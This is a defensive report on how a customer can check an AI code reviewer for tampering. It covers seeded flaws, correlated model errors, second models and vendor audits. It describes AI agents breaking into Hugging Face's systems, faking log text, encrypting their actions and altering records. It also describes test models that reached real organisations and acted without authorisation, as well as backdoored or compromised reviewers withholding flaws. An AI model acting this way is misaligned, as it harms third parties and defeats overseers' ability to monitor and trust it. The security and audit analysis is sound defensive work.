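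Larkfield can also add a second safeguard with little extra work. Each planted flaw already has a test that proves it works, so the release system can run those tests on every new version and block the version if it finds a planted flaw. The people who run the release system would need the tests, but not the list of planted flaws the reviewer missed. An attacker could use that list to learn which flaws are most likely to go undetected, so Larkfield should restrict it to a few people.

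A separate repository makes the test less realistic, since a compromised reviewer might detect that nothing from it is ever deployed. Larkfield can make the copy harder to distinguish from a live repository by giving it an ordinary name and a steady flow of harmless changes. Planting flaws in the live code would be more realistic, but for a company that handles payments, the risk probably outweighs the benefit.

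## Is a second AI model an independent check?

A second AI model from another company is a worthwhile check on Larkfield's reviewer, but it is only partly independent. To be useful, it has to fail on different cases from the reviewer, be good enough to catch serious flaws, work in an emergency and be trustworthy itself. Models from different companies often make the same ordinary mistakes, but tampering at one company is less likely to affect the other's model. A second model therefore probably protects better against a compromised vendor than against flaws that are hard for all models to detect.

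### A second compiler as an answer to Thompson

Diverse double-compiling, a defence against Thompson's corrupted compiler, is the classic example of using a second tool as a check. It tests whether a compiler's binary matches its source code. Wheeler (2009) developed it in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* from an idea Henry Spencer had posted online. To test a suspect compiler, A, Larkfield needs the source code of A, the source code of P (the compiler that supposedly built A), and a second compiler, T, from unrelated developers.

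1. T compiles the source code of P. Call the result P′.
2. P′ compiles the source code of A. Call the result A′.
3. Larkfield compares A′ with its copy of A, bit for bit.

P′ contains different machine instructions from P because a different compiler produced it. But it should behave as P's source code specifies, so it should compile A's source into exactly the binary that an uncompromised P would have produced. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and its source doesn't, A′ and A will differ.

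The test works only if T compiles P correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. T can be slow, since Larkfield uses it only for the test. P also has to produce the same output every time. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under such assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler in industrial use. After a match, anyone who reads the source code knows that it describes what the machine runs, though the code itself may still be harmful. The method can also detect an infected compiler that reproducible builds can miss.

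No check this exact exists for AI models. Two honest models often answer the same question differently, so a difference between them is weak evidence of tampering. McDanel proposes a looser version for AI-written code, which compares the output of several models and favours the code that scores best across them. How well this works depends on how independent the models' errors are.

### Separately written programs that fail together

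*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) found that separately written programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Engineers had long hoped that such programs would fail independently, so that they could run several versions at once and take the majority answer. In the experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program from one specification, without contacting one another. Each version passed 200 screening tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

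*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five AI agent systems and 23 models from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the screening. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong on about 115 of the million inputs, but this happened on 429. Using different agent systems gave little protection, since 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different systems failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

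Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for groups of three. However, one very poor program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the average for one program would have been about 173. Voting was much better at overruling an outlier than at correcting a mistake that many programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt,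 so running Larkfield's reviewer twice with different instructions is a poor substitute for using a second model.

### What shared misses cost

For a security tool, the most important failures are missed flaws. Suppose Larkfield's reviewer and a second tool each miss 20% of flaws. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each tool's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both tools miss 0.2² = 4% of flaws. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 100 serious flaws, the reviewer lets 20 through, and the second tool catches 16 of them in the first case but only eight in the second.

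A weaker second tool can be just as useful if it fails for unrelated reasons. If it missed 60% of flaws, independently of the first tool, the two together would also leave 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% undetected.

Larkfield can estimate this overlap by sending the same seeded flaws to both tools. Butler and Finelli warned in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail. Larkfield has an easier task because its tools fail often. With 290 seeds, it could distinguish an observed overlap of 12% from one of 4%, because the margins of error would be about four and two percentage points, respectively.

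### How alike models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Mistakes were more similar among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

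A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Buying from a second vendor therefore doesn't guarantee a different model.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for agreement by chance:

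κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For two equally accurate tools that either find a flaw or miss it, κ equals ρ in Larkfield's example. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This creates a conflict between two of Larkfield's conditions, because the most capable second reviewer may also be the one whose mistakes are most like the first's.

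Models also grade similar models too leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of other models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family but 67% of those from the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B. The bias toward similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One cause, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Larkfield's second reviewer should therefore differ from the coding agent as well as the first reviewer.

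These results come mostly from exam questions, so they don't show how often two security tools miss the same flaw. There is less direct evidence on that. *QuiLL* (2025), a study of a vulnerability assessment framework, tested older models such as GPT-4. Several models detected largely the same flaws, and no model correctly explained some of the other flaws. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers 14 models and 56 flaws. Only two of the flaws were fixed by just one model, so combining the models would have added little.

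The wolfSSL test described earlier is more encouraging. All three scanners missed the same 21 of the 64 flaws, compared with about 16 expected if their misses had been unrelated. The scanners had different harnesses, which may have made their misses less alike. Giving each detector a different view of the code can also help. *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026) describes detectors that caught one another's misses when one read the source code, another read its grammatical structure and a third read a map of the possible paths through it.

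### When only one model is compromised

Ordinary mistakes don't reliably predict what happens after an attack. Suppose an intruder makes Larkfield's reviewer withhold every flaw that involves refunds. The second model should still catch about 80% of those flaws if the intruder hasn't reached it and the flaws are no harder to find than average. An attacker who knew about both models might instead choose a kind of flaw that most models miss.

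Larkfield loses much of this protection if one compromise can affect both models. They might run on the same cloud servers, share a gateway or harness, derive from the same open-weight model, or have been trained on the same poisoned text. The second vendor might also write its software with the first vendor's coding agent. Roesner and Kohno expect that humans will often no longer be the root of trust in self-modifying AI systems.

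Some disagreement between the models is normal. In the example above, two uncompromised models would disagree on 32 of every 100 flaws if their misses were unrelated, and on 16 if ρ were 0.5. A long run of refund flaws that only the second model reported would be more suspicious.

Larkfield should investigate a flaw if either model reports it, because a vote can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. Unlike an exam candidate choosing between answers, Larkfield can often test a reported flaw. This approach produces more false alarms, but it prevents a compromised second model from cancelling the first one's warnings.

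### When hosted models refused Hugging Face's logs

A second model is little help if it stops working during an attack. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and first tried to analyse it with commercial models through their APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face explained that the filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

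The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. This kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's systems. AI agents using the model went through the full log, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

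Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that the attacking agents had left thousands of lines of invented log text, so the evidence needed careful checking. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The team recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had used and compared the actions with Hugging Face's own records. GLM-5.2 helped the team decode most of what the agents had encrypted.

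Hugging Face replaced the credentials known to be affected and began replacing others as a precaution, which gave some protection against anything the model's analysis had missed.

By running its own model, Hugging Face also avoided a conflict of interest that nobody knew about at the time. Sending the logs to an OpenAI model would have given the evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

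On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack*, this gave Hugging Face more advanced models to search its systems for flaws. By then, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun its reconstruction. Larkfield could apply for similar access before an emergency, but the vendor decides who gets it, and relying on that access is a poor choice if the vendor is under suspicion.

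Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure, but adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns defenders not to assume that their investigation tools will work on real attack material. Larkfield could test its tools in advance by running a practice investigation on logs from an old incident.

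### Whether to trust an open-weight model

Larkfield can run an open-weight model without an internet connection and keep the same copy for years. The model's developer then can't change it or see Larkfield's code. But any backdoor in the model when Larkfield downloaded it will still be there, and available scanners detect only some kinds. An unchanged copy also becomes outdated as people discover new types of flaw. Hugging Face reported no sign that GLM-5.2 had misled its team, but it would be hard to notice if a model left one stolen credential off a long list.

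A second model also gives attackers another target. If each model independently had a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised would be 0.04%, but the chance that at least one was would rise from 2% to almost 4%. Larkfield can limit the danger by restricting the second model as tightly as the log reader and giving it no power to overrule the first. A compromised second model could still waste time with false reports or withhold real ones, but Larkfield would have the first model's findings.

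### The dispute over open models for defenders

Hugging Face's experience soon became part of a political argument, as US officials considered action against open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. On 24 July 2026 a group of companies and organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

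Three days later NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 100 other organisations. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* presents the Hugging Face case as evidence that defenders need advanced models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. It accepts that people can misuse open models and calls for both open and closed ones. NVIDIA has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that many organisations would use to run their own models.

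NVIDIA credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion. Hugging Face's disclosure supports the narrower claim that the model made the investigation much faster. The developer and writer Simon Willison still considers the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is harming software security (Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

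Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He opposed a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they give customers more control. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly while a defence could take years.

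Amodei also argued that developers can't withdraw released weights and have great difficulty monitoring their use. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because its leading models are closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that didn't join the campaign, which Google and OpenAI supported.

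Larkfield can keep an open model for emergencies with little added risk for anyone else, because attackers can already download today's open models. Quality is also less of an obstacle than it was. Axios reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approaches the performance of leading US models. Which models developers should release is a harder question, and one incident can't settle it.

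Lack of independence may be a bigger problem. Amodei says that many of the companies that train models on rivals' outputs at industrial scale also release open-weight models. If Larkfield's backup model had been trained on the main vendor's outputs, the two might share some blind spots.

### Scanners, proofs and people

Checks that don't use a language model are more likely to fail for different reasons.

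| Second check | What it does well | Main weakness | Use in an emergency | What Larkfield has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vendor's hosted model | Finds many kinds of flaw | May share the reviewer's mistakes | May refuse attack material | The second vendor |
| Open-weight model on Larkfield's servers | Keeps data private and stays unchanged | May share mistakes or contain a backdoor | Works if Larkfield has prepared it | Whoever trained the model |
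| Conventional scanner | Applies known rules consistently | Misses flaws that no rule covers | Works offline | The scanner's maker and its rules |
| Formal verification | Covers every case of a stated rule | Covers only that rule | Usually too slow | The proof checker and the stated rule |
| Human reviewer | Understands the business and can question assumptions | Slow and expensive | Works, if staff are available | The reviewer's skill and honesty |

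A conventional scanner might have a rule that any function reading refunds must first check who is asking. Larkfield can often inspect such rules and keep the scanner's version fixed. Tal and colleagues, whose employer sells a scanner, concluded that AI agents and conventional scanners find different security gaps and work best together. The probable database flaw that Snyk's scanner did not report was in a mock function, so the AI models may have raised a false alarm.

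The scanner and the model should examine the code separately. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) deals with AI models that defer to a scanner's evidence when they judge code. If Larkfield shows the model the scanner's report first, any agreement may just be the model repeating the scanner's conclusion.

To use formal verification, Larkfield would state an exact rule, such as "no request from merchant A ever returns merchant B's refunds", and prove mathematically that its permission code always follows it. A proof checker, often a fairly small program, checks every step. An AI model can write the proof without Larkfield having to trust the model, because the checker should reject any false step.

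The proof would not cover a leak through something outside the verified code, such as an unprotected backup. The rule itself could also be wrong. Some of the failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment came from an ambiguous specification, and a proof based on the wrong reading would have the same problem.

People may make more varied mistakes than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If missed flaws were correlated to the same degree, two models that each miss 20% of flaws would leave about 16% uncaught by either, while two people with the same miss rate would leave 6% to 9%. Reviewing code is different from forecasting, though, and Knight and Leveson's programmers show that people can make the same mistakes too.

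Human reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the AI's, or they may follow it. They also can't read everything. If ten of Larkfield's 1,000 changes contained a serious flaw, a random sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Larkfield would get more from its reviewers by giving them the changes to payment and permission code and any changes on which the two models disagree.

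## What can outside auditors and testers establish?

Outside auditors can examine things that a vendor would never show Larkfield, such as secret weights, internal logs and records of past incidents. They can often find careless security, gaps between policy and practice, and mistakes in a vendor's account of a breach. They are much less likely to catch a vendor that deliberately deceives them, because the vendor usually decides what they see. Auditors and testers also make mistakes, and some in 2026 were serious.

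### Four kinds of outside check

If Larkfield asks whether anyone has tampered with its reviewer, the vendor might send a certificate, a penetration test report, a model evaluation or an account of an incident investigation. These documents support very different claims.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as who can log in to its servers and how it approves changes. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and a certificate means an assessor found the required policies and processes in place. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 requires the assessor to search a model for backdoors or count the flaws it misses.

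A certified organisation can still have serious security failures. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a SOC 2 Type I certification, but METR (2026) describes two near-misses. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from a researcher's personal cloud server and used about $600,000 of AI credits over three weeks. In May an outside researcher found that a public METR service could expose unpublished data, including some from sensitive models. METR believes no attacker reached that data. The certification may still be accurate, because it is an opinion on the design of METR's controls and can't cover what every employee does on a personal server. Two incidents at one organisation also can't show how often certificates are unreliable.

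In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into an agreed set of systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) value these tests because the testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones, instead of working through a checklist. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but testers who fail to get in may have missed one that others could find, or that they could have found themselves with more time.

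A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only ordinary user access, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators repeat their work. An incident investigation reconstructs a single breach from logs, files and interviews.

| Check | Claim it can support | Access it needs | Who usually pays | What it leaves open |
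|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate of controls | The vendor has suitable security processes and, for Type II, followed them | Policies, records and staff | The vendor | Whether the model and its findings are sound |
| Penetration test | A weakness exists, or these testers found no way in | Agreed systems, sometimes with accounts or source code | The owner of the systems | Systems outside the scope, and more patient attackers |
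| Model evaluation | The tested version behaves in a certain way under the test conditions | Anything from ordinary queries to weights and training data | The vendor, a government or a nonprofit | Later versions and untested triggers |
| Incident investigation | What happened in one breach | Logs, files, affected machines and staff | Usually the company with the breach | Periods and systems outside the scope |

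### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of the terms. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

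OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. The investigators' work did not cover the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

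OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request any further data.

METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 in free API credits for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

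The investigation gives Larkfield good evidence of how OpenAI's agents behaved, but almost none about whether the agents changed anything customers used, because that question was outside its scope.

### Checking evidence that a vendor supplies

The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For their last visit, OpenAI added a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This was a useful test for missing transcripts, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

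An auditor who chooses the sample has a large advantage over one who accepts the vendor's selection. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 incident records, and 20 of them contradict what it has told customers. An auditor who draws 100 at random from the complete list has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, but if the vendor picks the 100, the chance may be zero.

The agents had altered some of the records that OpenAI supplied, so a vendor can hand over false evidence in good faith. Auditors should compare the vendor's logs with records that the suspected intruder couldn't reach, such as another company's logs or an archive that nobody can overwrite.

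Another weakness of the analysis was its heavy reliance on AI agents, which the investigators used because three people couldn't read so many long transcripts in six days. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the break-in. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. A capable open-weight model on OpenAI's premises could have given the transcripts a more independent second reading without their leaving the building.

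### Voluntary access or legal powers

Critics who want stronger powers can point to OpenAI's control over the dates, the data and the redactions. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report also left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents. In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, according to CyberScoop.

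METR has called for deeper investigations in which investigators could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, it had access to transcripts and interviews, but not to the main model or the training data.

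Even so, METR valued OpenAI's voluntary cooperation and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". It thinks it is very valuable for outsiders to start investigating early, and OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected data while their own investigation was still under way. METR also feared that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in after a serious incident. It acknowledges that this concern influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

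An investigator who depends on future invitations has a reason to be tactful, as METR, to its credit, admits. Voluntary access probably produces more information, and sooner, when a vendor wants to know what went wrong. It is of little use against a dishonest vendor, which can refuse. Legal powers suit that case better, but officials may lack the expertise to interpret what they obtain. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors apply milder pressure by counting it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, which is already common practice in financial auditing.

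Companies can also offer better terms. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate several incidents involving Anthropic's models. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

### CrowdStrike's different role

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes only METR and Redwood Research as conducting an independent investigation. CrowdStrike was one of the advisers that OpenAI hired to validate its findings, but OpenAI's technical report lists it among "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", meaning the company's lawyers.

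CrowdStrike may well have seen more than METR did of what matters to customers. According to OpenAI's 29 July update, the advisers' work covered the models' actions inside OpenAI's own network, which was mostly outside METR's scope. But an expert who assists a company's lawyers works for that company, and legal privilege may let the company keep the expert's findings confidential. OpenAI did not list the findings its advisers validated, so customers can't tell whether CrowdStrike confirmed the statement that customer data was safe.

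Investigators of ordinary breaches sometimes get broad access. After an intrusion in June 2026, the software company Klue gave CrowdStrike access to all of its systems, logs, backups and engineers, with no limits on scope, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). CrowdStrike finished within three weeks. Klue then published a summary of the findings, so its customers relied partly on Klue's account. METR had much narrower access but wrote its own report. After a breach at its vendor, Larkfield would want an investigator to have the access Klue gave CrowdStrike and to write the report itself.

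### When the tester makes a mistake

Irregular builds security tests for AI developers. In July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models, working in Irregular's test environment, had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

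Anthropic's review was also incomplete, because the AI agents it used to search for incidents missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case of similar severity. Like the first search, this one used Anthropic's own model to check the company's models.

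Anthropic also changed its explanation, which shows that a vendor's first account of an incident can be sincere and still need substantial correction. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

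OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which a model broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. An SC Media commentary on testing contracts reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in a single test scenario. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. If several vendors use the same tester, one mistake can affect the results for all of them. Larkfield might think it had two independently tested models when both were tested in the same faulty environment.

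Such mistakes can also make the test results wrong, because the models weren't solving the problem the tester thought it had set. SC Media's commentary recommends that testers keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the network rules, the permitted targets and the model's settings. Without these records, a tester that discovers a fault months later may not be able to tell which results it affected.

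Government testers have had problems too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The model had internet access by design.

### Levels of assurance

A customer who reads "an independent auditor reviewed our systems" can't tell whether the auditor spent two weeks with an API or two years with full access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

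| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal documents | Obvious gaps and failures of basic safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, past incidents, and staff | Negligence, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
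| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware, and sites inspected at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

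The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought the two higher levels weren't yet feasible but might be in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they stand to benefit from wider demand for audits.

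Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. In that review, METR (2025) found Anthropic's evidence generally clear and reasonably complete, but criticised an imprecise claim about whether the model could hide its reasoning. In a later review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

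That last reason would only weakly support a claim about Larkfield's reviewer, because weeks of public use would reveal little about a model that fails to report one particular kind of flaw.

AAL-2 would be more useful to Larkfield. At that level, auditors check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and they can repeat some of the vendor's tests to see whether the vendor described them accurately. The auditors still assume that the vendor isn't actively deceiving them, so an AAL-2 audit could expose a vendor's failure to protect its weights but might miss a backdoor that its executives had agreed to plant.

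The scope of an audit matters as much as its level. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the whole company, because auditors can be right about one product and still give a misleading picture of the vendor. A vendor might protect its public API well but leave its training systems and stored weights exposed. An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's commercial service in July 2026 could have missed the agents that had taken over part of its research systems. However, an auditor examining a whole company may never check whether a code reviewer overlooks flaws in refund software, so Larkfield should make sure the audit covers the claims it cares about.

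Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring the live service continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the conditions it relied on changed. If the audit report included a hash of a hosted model's weights, hardware attestation could reveal a later change to those weights.

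### Deeper access without handing over the model

A vendor has good reason not to send its weights to an auditor, because a thief could steal them from the auditor. In May 2026, attackers probed the public systems of METR, an outside evaluator, in a sustained campaign, possibly to gain access to advanced AI models.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes two levels of access between black-box and white-box. With grey-box access, the auditor can see some internal values or the probabilities behind an answer. With de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights.

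De facto white-box access suits closed models because the weights stay on the vendor's machines. An auditor could use it to scan the reviewer for simple backdoors, with the limitations described earlier. One technique measures how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its input or weights, since an unusual pattern can point to a trigger.

Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations at the vendor's premises but considered them impractical in early 2025. METR's visits to OpenAI suggest that at least short on-site evaluations are now practical. Brundage and colleagues describe further precautions from other industries, such as the "clean team" in company mergers, which studies confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. An AI vendor could likewise show its most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on computers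 that the vendor supplies and monitors.

Some of this work could happen remotely inside trusted execution environments. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, a system from OpenMined, in secure parts of NVIDIA chips. The aim is to protect the vendor's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the vendor. So far they have used it only on small systems that don't serve customers.

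The auditor's tests need protection because a vendor that sees them could train its model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want vendors to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest including marked data so that auditors can later detect whether a model has trained on it.

### Sharing one audit among customers

Larkfield couldn't justify paying $1 million to audit one supplier, and its vendor would probably refuse to open its systems to every customer separately. Customers could instead share one audit. If 200 of them split the cost, each would pay $5,000, and the vendor would have to accommodate only one team.

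SOC 2 reports already work in a similar way, since one accountant does the work and many customers read the report. But the vendor usually chooses and pays the accountant. Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and they cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Financial rules often treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it pays 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A specialist in AI audits could easily reach that threshold with a single client, because there are few leading AI companies.

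A group of customers could choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund, regardless of what it finds. The lead auditor should own no shares in the vendor, and the auditor's staff should disclose any financial ties to the vendor and any recent jobs there. The vendor would still control access, so the customers would need enough buying power to persuade it to cooperate.

The group would also have to agree on how much of the report each party sees. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Customers could ask for a version between the two, under a confidentiality agreement. Larkfield would need at least the dates, model versions and tests, any access the vendor refused, and the unresolved problems that could affect its own service.

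A shared audit works best for things all customers depend on, such as the vendor's signing keys, model weights, update process and incident records. It would probably miss tampering aimed only at Larkfield, so Larkfield would still need to test the tool with its own seeded flaws.

Sharing also makes every customer depend on the same auditor, much as several vendors depended on Irregular. If the auditor overlooked a problem, all 200 customers would miss it. They could reduce that risk by changing auditors every few years, or by paying a different firm to repeat a random sample of the work. Brundage and colleagues also want an independent body to inspect AI auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States.

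## What arrangement should a customer set up with its vendor and outside testers?

A customer should run a few checks on a fixed schedule, get the vendor to agree in writing to the notice and records those checks need, and practise working without the vendor. The Anthropic and OpenAI standard terms in force in 2026 include some notice and audit rights, but mostly for personal data, so a customer that wants to be told about tampering with a model has to negotiate for that. EU law gives financial companies more bargaining power, but does little for most other customers.

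### Three programmes for three sizes of company

The programmes below are worked examples, not industry averages. They assume staff time costs $100 an hour and writing and proving one seeded flaw takes an hour. Real costs could easily be half or double.

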